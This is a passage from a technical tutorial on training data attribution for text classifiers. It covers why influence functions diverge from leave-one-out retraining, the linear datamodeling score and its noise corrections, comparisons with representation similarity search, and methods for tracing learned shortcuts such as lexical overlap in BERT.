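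The *warm-start gap* arises because leave-one-out retraining starts from the original initial weights, whereas the influence formula describes a small movement away from the finished model. In linear or logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, both starting points lead to the same solution. But a neural network has many good solutions, and the one training reaches depends on the starting weights.

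The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current weights. A damped score therefore describes a model that adjusts to the deletion but stays close to those weights.

The *non-convergence gap* is the change caused by continuing to train a model that stopped early, and it can be much larger than the effect of removing training examples.

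Bae and colleagues define a quantity that includes all three. The *proximal Bregman response* to removing an example z is the set of weights θ that minimises

average of D(new output, current output) − (1/*n*) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the current weights, λ is the damping, and the average runs over the whole training set. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output for a training example has moved:

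D(new, current) = L(new) − L(current) − (slope of L at current) × (new − current)

For the usual classification loss, minimising D means training on the model's current probabilities instead of the labels. The first term therefore keeps the model's other predictions close to their current values, the second makes the model worse at z, and the third keeps the weights close to where they started. The influence formula is a linear approximation to the result.

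Suppose training of the four-review model from earlier stopped at *w* = 0.30, before reaching the best value of 3/7. If we delete review A and train the model until it converges, *w* rises to 0.33 and the query's loss falls by 0.023. That makes A look like an opposing example, but the loss fell only because training finished. The proximal Bregman response, without damping, lowers *w* to 0.18 and raises the query's loss by 0.088. The influence formula at *w* = 0.30 predicts a rise of 0.070, which has the right sign and roughly the right size.

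Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the effect under each of the three kinds of retraining with the influence scores. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
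| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores barely predict the effect of retraining from scratch but follow the proximal Bregman response fairly closely. The two remaining true errors come from the linear approximation and the inexact inverse of the Hessian. For most networks, both were at least ten times smaller than the gaps. For a small transformer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Bae and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the mismatch, as Basu and colleagues had, but found no strong link with depth.

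This counters the objection that the scores are noise, but it only helps people who want to know what the proximal Bregman response measures. That probably includes anyone asking which examples the finished model relies on. According to Bae and colleagues, the scores also work for finding wrong labels. Someone who plans to delete examples and fine-tune again from the pretrained encoder needs to predict the result of retraining, and the first column of the table is discouraging for that use. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* addresses the same use. It starts from the scores' poor match with retraining and examines five assumptions behind the formula that are problematic for large networks.

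### Noise between training runs

The first column may also look worse than it should, because the effect of a single deletion is hard to measure. Basu and colleagues measured such effects on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, and got correlations below 0.15. They then trained the same model for two more passes through the data without deleting anything. The loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of one photograph. They suggested testing groups of examples instead.

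Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise from training seeds. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 or 400 random halves of the training set and trained on every half with 20 or 40 seeds, or 8,000 to 12,000 models per task. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The ratio was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI (the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). BERT is probably less noisy than the image network because every run starts from the same pretrained encoder.

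The ratio of 0.19 applies to changes that swap half the training set, and random variation between seeds matters much more when measuring the effect of one example. As a rough calculation, if the effects of examples add up, the spread between random halves of 50,000 examples is about 112 times the effect of a typical example. The spread between seeds is 0.44 times as large (the square root of 0.19), or about 49 typical effects. Even reducing the random error to the size of one typical effect would take about 4,750 runs with the example and 4,750 without it. For an example with ten times the typical effect, reducing the error to the size of its effect would take about 48 of each.

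A leave-one-out test with five seeds can't confirm that a single training example influences BERT's predictions unless the effect is extraordinarily large. Removing groups of examples solves this problem because effects in the same direction add up. Using the same seeds for every group also helps, because any effect a seed has on all groups equally cancels out when the groups are compared.

Some researchers account for the randomness by studying how the training data changes the distribution of outputs across training runs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes this approach, called distributional attribution.

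### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent papers compare methods with the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. For one query, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each usually half its size.
2. Train a model on each subset, with several seeds, and record its average output for the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
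4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs.

The LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. It is 1 if the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order they give is unrelated to the right one.

The model's four training reviews have six subsets of two. The query has one positive word, so the model's output for it is the retrained *w*.

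| Reviews kept | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | +0.373 | 1.00 |
| A and B | +0.280 | 0.60 |
| B and C | +0.280 | 0.60 |
| A and D | −0.280 | 0.00 |
| C and D | −0.280 | 0.00 |
| B and D | −0.373 | 0.20 |

The only mistake is in the last row. The sum puts B and D at the bottom, but B offsets D better than A or C does. The influence formula misses this because it underestimates the effect of B, which has high leverage. The rank correlation is 0.82.

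The LDS has a practical advantage over the remove-and-retrain test because the same retrained models can be used for every query. For 10,000 sentences, training on 100 random halves with two seeds each would take about eight hours, if each run takes half of the earlier five minutes. But the LDS measures the quality of the whole ranking, and most of the examples in a random half are ordinary. A method can do well on the LDS and still get the top ten wrong, so claims about a query's top examples should also be checked with the remove-and-retrain test.

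Noise limits how high the score can go. If the observed outputs average *R* seeds and the noise ratio is λ (unrelated to the damping here), even perfect predictions reach an ordinary correlation of only 1/√(1 + λ/*R*). With one seed, this is 0.92 for Vary and colleagues' BERT and 0.48 for their image network. With five seeds, it is 0.98 and 0.77. Vary and colleagues remove the effect by running two seeds per subset, estimating the noise from how much the pairs disagree, and subtracting it. This let them estimate the five-seed LDS equally accurately with two to five times fewer training runs.

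Using too few subsets also lowers the score on average. With ten subsets and a true LDS of 0.40, the expected result is about 0.035 too low. Averaging over more queries doesn't help, because the bias is the same for all of them. Vary and colleagues correct it with a formula that dates from 1948:

corrected LDS = ((*M* + 1) × LDS − 3 × Kendall's tau) / (*M* − 2)

where *M* is the number of subsets.

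### How the methods compare

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and compared four methods on 50 queries, using 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with gradients and curvature held constant in each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

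The scores improve as the methods account for more of the training run. MAGIC's near-perfect result shows that the effects of training data on GPT-2 are predictable in principle, even with a method that assigns one number to each example. The low scores therefore come mostly from the approximations, at least in this setting.

Averaging scores over several trained models improves them with less computation. Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC scores over ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 and reached an LDS of 0.464. Quirke and colleagues' 0.257 came from different training settings, so the difference isn't due to averaging alone. For a BERT classifier that trains in five minutes, training ten copies takes less than an hour, but computing the scores also takes ten times as long.

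### When effects don't add up

Step 3 of the LDS adds up scores, which assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. Quirke and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, using an example with four groups of training data. A model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2, and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group gets a quarter of the credit, so the scores of any two groups add up to a half. But the model succeeds with four of the six possible pairs and fails with the other two (1 with 2, and 3 with 4). Because the sums are all equal, the rank correlation is undefined, although the individual scores are exact.

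Something similar could easily happen in sentiment data. A classifier might need one review to learn the word "unfulfilling" and another to learn how "but" works, with several interchangeable reviews available for each. Deleting any one of these reviews would then leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

Heidari and colleagues propose a model that predicts the outcome of training from which groups of training examples are included. It uses tensor networks to store the many possible interactions between groups compactly. They tested it with a simple word-count classifier on AG News, dividing the articles into ten groups. When fitted to the results for 128 of the 1,024 combinations, an additive model had a normalised squared error of 0.52 on the rest, compared with 0.04 for the better of two tensor networks. Fitting the additive model to 512 combinations only reduced its error to 0.48.

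These were drastic changes, however. Each group held articles on a single topic, so some combinations left out a topic altogether. With RoBERTa, Heidari and colleagues used eight groups that differed in features such as text length, duplication and wrong labels, and fine-tuned 4,608 LoRA adapters to cover every combination. After 128 combinations, the tensor network's median error in estimating each group's contribution was 0.33, barely better than the additive model's 0.36. Simpler interaction models did better than the tensor networks when results were averaged over different numbers of observed combinations.

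Assuming that the effects of individual examples add up is reasonable for small deletions but not for large ones. Bae and colleagues also found that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training set. A deletion test should therefore include small groups as well as the usual 10%, even though the effects of small groups are harder to measure.

### From generative models to classifiers

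Most of the recent measurements come from generative models and apply only partly to classifiers. The ranking of methods in Quirke and colleagues' comparison probably carries over, because it follows from how much of the training run each method uses, which matters in the same way when fine-tuning a classifier. The measured values probably don't carry over, because a GPT-2 query is a whole passage whose loss combines the predictions for hundreds of tokens, while a classifier makes one decision between a few labels. A classifier that fits its training data well also has tiny residuals, which are rare with long texts.

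The corrections for noise have better support. Vary and colleagues tested them on the BERT classifier as well as on GPT-2 and the image network, and the corrections reduced the number of training runs needed on all three.

Deletion tests on generative models also agree with Han and colleagues' results. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score the training tokens of a language model with 7 billion weights by their effect on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Removing the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from removing random tokens. In Han and colleagues' test, the ratio was 3.6 for the sentiment task, while random deletion had too little effect on the inference task to give a meaningful ratio. MAGIC is far more accurate than the method Han and colleagues used, so repeating the sentiment test with MAGIC scores would show how much of the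 difference comes from the method.

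## Influence functions compared with plain similarity search

Influence scores pass some retraining tests, but a simpler method might pass them too. *Representation similarity* runs every training text through the fine-tuned classifier, stores the vector that enters the output layer, and retrieves the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's. It needs no gradients or Hessian, and the stored vectors can be reused for every query. If it finds equally useful examples, there is little reason to compute influence scores.

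### Nearest neighbours in BERT

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared similarity search with gradient methods on BERT in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT on the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, reaching 90.6% accuracy, and on 10,000 MNLI pairs, reaching 71.2%. For similarity search, they used Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two vectors), cosine similarity, and the dot product, which also grows with the vectors' lengths. The gradient methods were influence functions, their normalised version (RelatIF), gradient similarity, the cosine version of gradient similarity, and representer points.

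The similarity rankings correlated only modestly with the gradient rankings. Among the gradient methods, leaving out the Hessian hardly changed the rankings, and influence scores from BERT's top five layers closely followed those from the output layer alone. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore used only the output layer in their other experiments. That choice may have favoured the similarity methods, since the output layer often gives poor influence scores when the encoder was also fine-tuned.

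Two different rankings can be equally useful, so the researchers also ran a remove-and-retrain test. For each of 50 queries, they deleted the top 50 or 500 training examples and recorded the change in the probability of the label the model originally chose.

| Method | SST-2, 50 deleted | SST-2, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
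| Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Normalised influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
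| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

With 500 deletions on SST-2, influence (−0.526) and Euclidean distance (−0.540) are effectively tied, because the gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the random deletion results (about 0.02). On MNLI, influence did clearly better with 500 deletions (−0.407 against −0.266). With 50 deletions, all three kinds of similarity did better than random deletion, but influence did not.

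The advantage on MNLI seems to come from the residuals. Gradient similarity, which includes them, had the largest effect. Gradient cosine, which uses the labels but cancels most of the residual's size, did about as well as plain similarity.

The sizes of these effects are harder to trust than the comparison between methods. Deleting 500 of 6,920 sentences lowered the probability by about 50 percentage points, while Han and colleagues deleted 1,000 of 10,000 and saw a drop of 6 points. Nothing in the two set-ups obviously explains the difference.

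Another test checks whether a ranking depends on what the model has learned. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked the training examples with the trained model and again with a randomly initialised one. The two rankings should be unrelated. For the similarity methods, the correlations were between −0.002 and 0.056. On SST-2, the correlations were −0.296 for influence and −0.290 for gradient similarity, which counts against both methods, though on MNLI both were close to zero.

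Pezeshkpour and colleagues also added a random word to each training text and used the result as a query, expecting the original text to rank first. On SST-2, it did so in more than 99% of cases for Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, 96% for normalised influence, 0.7% for the dot product, and 0.01% for plain influence. The figure for plain influence is about one in 6,920, which would result if the same training sentence ranked first for every query. They attribute it to examples with very large gradients, the problem that normalisation addresses. Given the dot product's low score, a similarity search should use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity.

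### Overlap and running time

Similarity search also did well at exposing a known shortcut, the use of lexical overlap to predict entailment. For HANS pairs that the model misclassified as entailments, Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured the lexical overlap of the top-ranked training pair. It averaged 0.40 for random pairs, 0.43 for plain influence, 0.55 for normalised influence, and 0.56 for both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Vectors from a general-purpose sentence encoder not trained on the task gave at most 0.39. Fine-tuning therefore grouped high-overlap pairs together in the vector space.

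This doesn't quite show that similarity search finds the cause of the error. When the model classifies a pair as entailment, the pair's nearest neighbours are probably other pairs that it classifies as entailment, and those may have high overlap anyway. Random pairs with the same predicted label would have been a better baseline than random pairs in general.

The full version of influence functions is far slower than similarity search. On a graphics card from 2015, computing influence over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per query, so scoring all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences would take about six days. Similarity search would take 0.2 seconds for the whole set. But computing influence for the output layer alone took less than 0.01 seconds per query, so for a frozen encoder with a trained output layer, both methods are practically instant and running time is no reason to prefer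 similarity search.

### Similarity and influence in large language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) judged influence functions much more harshly in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 and Mistral, two generative models with 7 billion weights each. In the emotion task, the model classifies a sentence as expressing one of five emotions. In the grammar task, it applies one of ten transformations to a sentence. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class as the query.

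| Method | Emotion, Llama 2 | Emotion, Mistral | Grammar, Llama 2 | Grammar, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 26.7% | 43.8% | 14.0% | 54.0% |
| LiSSA | 27.2% | 43.7% | 15.0% | 54.1% |
| DataInf | 33.2% | 35.5% | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| Representation similarity | 88.5% | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

If the classes are equally common, random choice would score 20% on emotions and 10% on grammar, so some of the influence results are barely better than chance. Models fine-tuned on data selected by similarity were also more accurate on these two tasks than models fine-tuned on data selected by influence. The gradient-based methods did work on a third task, simple arithmetic problems, where they scored 94% to 99%.

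Li and colleagues blame the poor results partly on the inverse Hessian. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has curvature in only a few directions, so its damped inverse is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, and the influence function reduces to gradient similarity. The near-identical results for LiSSA and gradient similarity fit this account. But the argument holds only if the damping is also large compared with the curvature, because otherwise even a few steeply curved directions can change the ranking.

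They also found that the gradient-based methods were unstable over the course of fine-tuning, while similarity stayed accurate. In their view, the most fundamental reason is that changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on its safety training by 91 percentage points, while fine-tuning it on harmless ones changed the rate by 0.24 points. The weights moved the same distance in both cases. This is a good argument against measuring influence by distance, but the influence formula multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so two movements of equal length can get very different scores.

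A bigger problem is that the test assumes the most influential example shares the query's class. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* for a different purpose, which was to check whether users would find an explanation plausible. In their experiments, plain influence scored 0.372, cosine similarity in the last hidden layer 0.888, and gradient cosine 0.996. Gradients can therefore pass the test easily once they are normalised, but none of the gradient-based methods in the table above normalises them.

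### Checking similarity against retraining

Similarity search did much worse in papers that measured the effect on the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, computed the linear datamodeling score for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, on four datasets. Similarity search averaged 0.04 with the model's own last-layer vectors and 0.08 with vectors from GTE-Small, a general text encoder, while LoGra, an influence method that compresses and normalises gradients, averaged 0.18. In a test reported in *LoRIF*, representation similarity beat LoGra on the relevance of the texts it retrieved (2.83 against 2.49) but scored far lower on their measured effect (0.144 against 0.546). Similarity search seems good at finding examples that look like explanations, so it is easy to overrate.

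Sun and colleagues' own method, AirRep, trains an encoder to produce vectors that predict influence. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded each copy's loss on held-out examples. AirRep starts from GTE-Small and learns to give the higher score to whichever of two subsets led to the lower loss. Scoring a new example then takes one pass through the small encoder, with no gradients.

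AirRep reached an average score of 0.26 and was about 80 times as fast as LoGra. Part of its lead comes from giving more weight to the examples most related to the query when it scores a group. A version that averaged the examples' vectors scored 0.20, only slightly above LoGra, so AirRep's advantage may be smaller when someone wants to read the top ten examples for one query.

Training the encoder for a new task takes more computation than it saves unless the dataset is large. Sun and colleagues put the break-even point against a smaller version of LoGra at about 475,000 examples, which is more than MNLI contains. An encoder they had already trained transferred to new datasets and to models of up to 7 billion weights, so retraining it may not be necessary. But a ready-made encoder gives the same scores whichever classifier made the prediction, so it can't be used to explain why one BERT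 model misclassified the suspense drama review when another, trained on the same reviews with a different seed, got it right.

### Do the methods agree?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 7 generative models and 5 tasks. They grouped the methods into four families by whether they use gradients, the model's internal vectors, vectors from a separate text encoder, or shared words. Methods in the same family mostly treated the same documents as similar, although their full rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low throughout.

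In one test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% were those where one method measured shared words and the other used a text encoder. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a method used as a stand-in for one that needs more compute should come from the same family. They tested text generation and note that classifiers may behave differently. Their rank correlations were also considerably lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues found for BERT.

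Gradient similarity needs care as a substitute for the influence function, even though both use gradients. The two methods' rankings had little correlation on average, yet each method was good at predicting which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about individual comparisons but not about the full ranking. However, their predictor fits a single weight for each query, so it can only keep a method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about +0.5 if the order is kept, or −0.5 if it is reversed. If the average correlation is near zero, the two orders are probably similar for some queries and close to reversed for others.

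Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, are more optimistic about combining influence and similarity methods. They compared EK-FAC influence with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores shared words, on 100,000 documents. For the language model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. When they used gradients without the Hessian, the overlap with BM25 was only 1%. They suggest searching by similarity first and then ranking the results by influence. But a search limited to BM25's top 1,000 documents would miss 72% of the 100 most influential ones.

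### What similarity leaves out

Similarity search doesn't use the training labels, so it can't separate supporting examples from opposing ones. An output-layer influence score has two factors, the residuals and the similarity of the vectors, and similarity search uses only the similarity.

The invented review "A handsome, gripping period thriller" had a raw score of +0.016 for the suspense drama. If an annotator had labelled it negative and the model had still assigned a probability of 0.95 to positive, its score would be −0.308, making it a strong opposing example. Its similarity to the suspense drama would be 0.9 with either label.

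The near-copy test on SST-2 probably shows the same thing. Gradient cosine did not rank the original sentence first in about 4% of cases, and checking the top ten instead of only the top result hardly helped. We would expect these failures when the model misclassifies the original training sentence. Its label then contradicts the prediction, which puts it at the opposing end of the list even though its text is almost identical to the query.

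This matters most for finding wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, where a fifth of the labels were wrong, Li and colleagues also tried representation similarity. Only 22% of the images it ranked highest had wrong labels, barely more than the 20% expected from a random selection. Multiplying the similarity by a training signal based on the residual raised this to 43%.

The effect was larger in their test with Qwen3-8B and wrong answers to science questions. Similarity alone found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.10, about equal to their share of the data. Adding signals from both the training example and the query raised the precision to 0.98. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), by the same four authors as the 2024 paper, also combines the two kinds of information. It compares texts using both the model's vector for the end of the prompt and a gradient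 from the start of the response.

### Which one to use

Similarity search is the better choice for finding near-duplicates of a query or checking whether the training data contains anything like it. It should use cosine or Euclidean distance and the fine-tuned classifier's vectors. It's also a sensible first step in investigating an error, provided the neighbours are sorted by label. If the suspense drama's closest neighbours include several reviews labelled positive that should be labelled negative, the developer may not need an influence function.

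Influence functions are better than similarity search for estimating what would happen if a training example were removed. They are also better for ranking suspected label errors, and for tasks with three or more labels, where comparing labels is not enough to tell which examples support the prediction. Even with a fine-tuned encoder, they can be worth the extra time for a few important queries.

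For hundreds of queries on a large training set, the only feasible option may be to search by similarity first and compute influence scores only for the examples found. Scoring the full training set for a few of those queries is worthwhile because it shows how many of the most influential examples the search misses.

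## What influential examples reveal about learned features

Suppose "handsome" appears in several of the reviews that most supported the suspense drama's positive label. The classifier may have learned to treat "handsome" as praise, but those reviews may also share a genre, a length or a way of hedging, and it could have learned any of these instead. A claim about what the model learned therefore requires finding the part of each review that accounts for its influence and then checking that the model responds to it.

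### Salient words and influential examples

The query's saliency map is the easiest clue to get. If a word drives the prediction, training examples that contain it should be influential. To test this, Han and colleagues picked the words with the most positive, most negative and median saliency in each query, found the training examples that contained each word, and averaged those examples' influence scores. They counted only examples with the predicted label, because saliency measures support for that label and a word in examples with a different label affects that support only indirectly.

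For sentiment, examples containing the most supportive word generally had the highest influence. For inference, the trend went the other way.

Their word-deletion test, described earlier for the ten most influential training examples, gave the same split. It also appears in the top 100:

| Word deleted from the query | Sentiment: top 100 kept | Inference: top 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 72.0% | 54.9% |
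| Middling saliency | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 82.4% | 40.9% |

Word overlap may explain the inference result. All the inference queries come from HANS, where every hypothesis word also appears in the premise. Deleting one of those words from the premise breaks the complete overlap, while deleting a word from the hypothesis preserves it. A deletion could therefore remove the shortcut regardless of the word's saliency. Reporting the two kinds of deletion separately would test this.

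In sentiment analysis, it makes sense to start from the salient word and look for the training examples that made it salient, but a single word is a poor starting point for natural language inference.

### Tracing one word's saliency

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, trace a word's saliency with the influence formula itself. The saliency *s* of a query word depends on the model's weights, as the loss does, so it can replace the loss:

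influence on saliency = −∇s · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇s is the gradient of the saliency with respect to the weights. The minus sign makes the result positive when the training example z raises the word's saliency. The only change to the LiSSA calculation is that the loop starts from −∇s instead of the gradient of the query's loss.

Meng and colleagues' definition of saliency is a weak point. They sum the entries of the gradient of the label's probability with respect to the word's vector. This sum measures how the probability would change if every number in the vector rose by the same tiny amount, which has no obvious meaning for a word. Han and colleagues multiply the gradient by the vector, which roughly estimates the effect of blanking the word out. Their version would fit into the same formula.

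To find which words make a training example influential, Meng and colleagues replace one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recompute the influence. The drop in influence is that word's contribution. They don't have to repeat the slow part, multiplying the inverse Hessian by ∇s, so a 20-word sentence needs only 21 gradients.

The best example is a negative review that the model classified as positive. It begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and goes on to recommend "lowering your expectations". The most salient word for the wrong label was "best". The five training examples that contributed most to its saliency included "another best of the year selection" and "a terrific b movie – in fact, the best in recent memory". For the correct label, the top training examples included "below is well below expectations" and "low comedy does n't come much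 lower", which suggests that the model had also learned something useful about "lowering".

Meng and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the praise in "best of the year" from the neutral "best way". However, two of the five training examples contain "best way", and one of them calls a comedy "very silly – and in the best way". The model may instead have learned to treat "best way" as favourable because reviewers who liked a film used the phrase more often. Counting the positive and negative training reviews that contain it would help to decide between the two explanations, which need different fixes.

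Meng and colleagues also tested the method by rewriting the training data. For each test review, they replaced an influential word in a training review with a synonym chosen to lower the saliency of the word that supported the correct answer. When they retrained BERT, accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.2% to 68.1% with one altered example per test review, and to 2.1% with ten.

IMDB has as many test reviews as training reviews, so these edits may have changed much of the training set. The experiment also didn't compare them with random synonym swaps. Still, random damage would push a two-label classifier's accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain a fall to 2%. The edits must have had much of the effect that the method predicted.

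### Highlighting the words inside training examples

*Training-feature attribution* skips the query's saliency map and looks directly for the words that make a training example influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, introduced it as part of a four-step search for shortcuts:

1. Collect queries on which a shortcut should cause errors, either from an ordinary validation set or by writing difficult cases.
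2. Find the most influential training examples for each query and highlight the words behind their influence.
3. Count the highlighted words across all the queries to find single-word shortcuts. Read the highlighted examples to find more abstract patterns.
4. Edit the queries to see whether the suspected shortcut changes the predictions.

One way to highlight words is to take the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word vector in the training example. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A third option is to train a small logistic regression on word counts to separate the most influential examples from the least influential, then list the words with the largest weights.

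Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested these methods on two known shortcuts. One is that some IMDB reviews contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10", which reveals the label. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and chose 100 test reviews with ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with a 1 in positive reviews and a 10 in negative reviews changed 38%, so the model was using the ratings. They then checked whether a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words for each review.

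The second shortcut was lexical overlap. For HANS pairs that the model misclassified as entailments, the test was whether the top word in the influential training pair appeared in both its premise and hypothesis.

| Method | IMDB: rating found | HANS: shared word found |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Saliency of the query, gradient | 64% | – |
| Saliency of the query, integrated gradients | 78% | – |
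| Normalised influence, no highlighting | 0% | 32.0% |
| Normalised influence with gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Normalised influence with integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Normalised influence with logistic regression | 48% | – |
| Euclidean distance with gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Euclidean distance with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Euclidean distance with logistic regression | 99% | – |

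Highlighting helps a lot on IMDB, though the 0% for unhighlighted influence overstates the gain. That method counts every word in the influential reviews equally, so common words fill the top five. The best combinations beat the query's own saliency map, but the worst do considerably worse. Logistic regression found the rating 99% of the time with one way of choosing examples and 48% with the other. A developer who doesn't yet know the shortcut can't tell which combination to trust, so it is safer to run several and investigate the words that keep coming up.

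On HANS, gradient highlighting barely improved on unhighlighted influence (37.9% against 32.0%), while the versions based on Euclidean distance did about twice as well. The choice of training pairs probably explains little of the gap, because the group's earlier comparison found almost the same overlap in the top pairs from both methods. The highlighting itself seems to work better on distances. Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed influence scores from BERT's output layer only, so including more layers might narrow the gap.

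The HANS measure is also lenient because it counts any highlighted word that occurs in both sentences as a success, even if the model responds to the word itself rather than to the overlap.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted shortcuts in IMDB to see whether people can use these explanations. In one version, they inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" and "bizarre" into positive training reviews. The other versions used first names and pronouns. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing then tried to identify the planted words from ten misclassified reviews, with a different explanation method for each type of shortcut. They could also submit their own texts to the model.

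| Explanation shown | Shortcuts found | Texts submitted | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Saliency map of the query | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only whole reviews gave up early. With nine sessions per method, the gap between the saliency map and the highlighted reviews could easily be due to chance, but the result for influential reviews without highlighting is so low that chance probably doesn't explain it. Long training texts need highlighting before anyone tries to interpret them. The students also had an easier task than most developers, because they knew that a shortcut existed and that it was a set of words.

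Other researchers have since extended the idea to image classifiers (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025) and generative language models (*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, 2026). The second method updates copies of the model on the query and measures how much the probability of each word in a training text differs between them. In one factual example, it highlighted the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". It can't be used directly on a BERT classifier, which assigns probabilities to labels, not to the words of its input.

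### Measuring a suspected shortcut

When the suspected feature is a number, such as lexical overlap, a developer can test it across the whole training set instead of reading the top few examples. Han and colleagues compute an influence score for every training pair, standardise the scores, and fit a curve that relates them to the pairs' overlap:

overlap = *a*s² + *b*s + *c*

In this formula, *s* is the standardised influence score. If the model uses overlap, high-overlap pairs should gather at both ends of the ranking, because those labelled entailment support a prediction of entailment and those with the other label oppose it. The curve is then U-shaped, so the quadratic coefficient *a* is positive. For an irrelevant feature, *a* should be about zero.

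| Queries | Average quadratic coefficient |
|---|---|
| HANS pairs predicted as entailment | +3.28 × 10⁻³ |
| HANS pairs predicted as non-entailment | +3.30 × 10⁻³ |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | +0.65 × 10⁻³ |

Overlap is measured as a fraction, so, ignoring the linear term, a coefficient of 3.3 × 10⁻³ means that a training pair whose score is five standard deviations from the average has about 8 percentage points more overlap than a pair with an average score. At ten standard deviations, the difference is 33 points. For the MNLI queries, these differences are under 2 points and 6.5 points.

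The two HANS rows are nearly identical. In one HANS pair, the premise is "Since the author introduced the actors, the senators called the tourists" and the hypothesis is "The senators called the tourists". The model wrongly predicted non-entailment, yet the coefficient was +3.59 × 10⁻³. Han and colleagues infer that the model still detects the overlap in such cases. If so, something else in the pair must have led it to predict non-entailment, but the coefficient doesn't identify what. McCoy and colleagues' original test couldn't have detected this sensitivity to overlap, because it counts how often a model answers "entailment".

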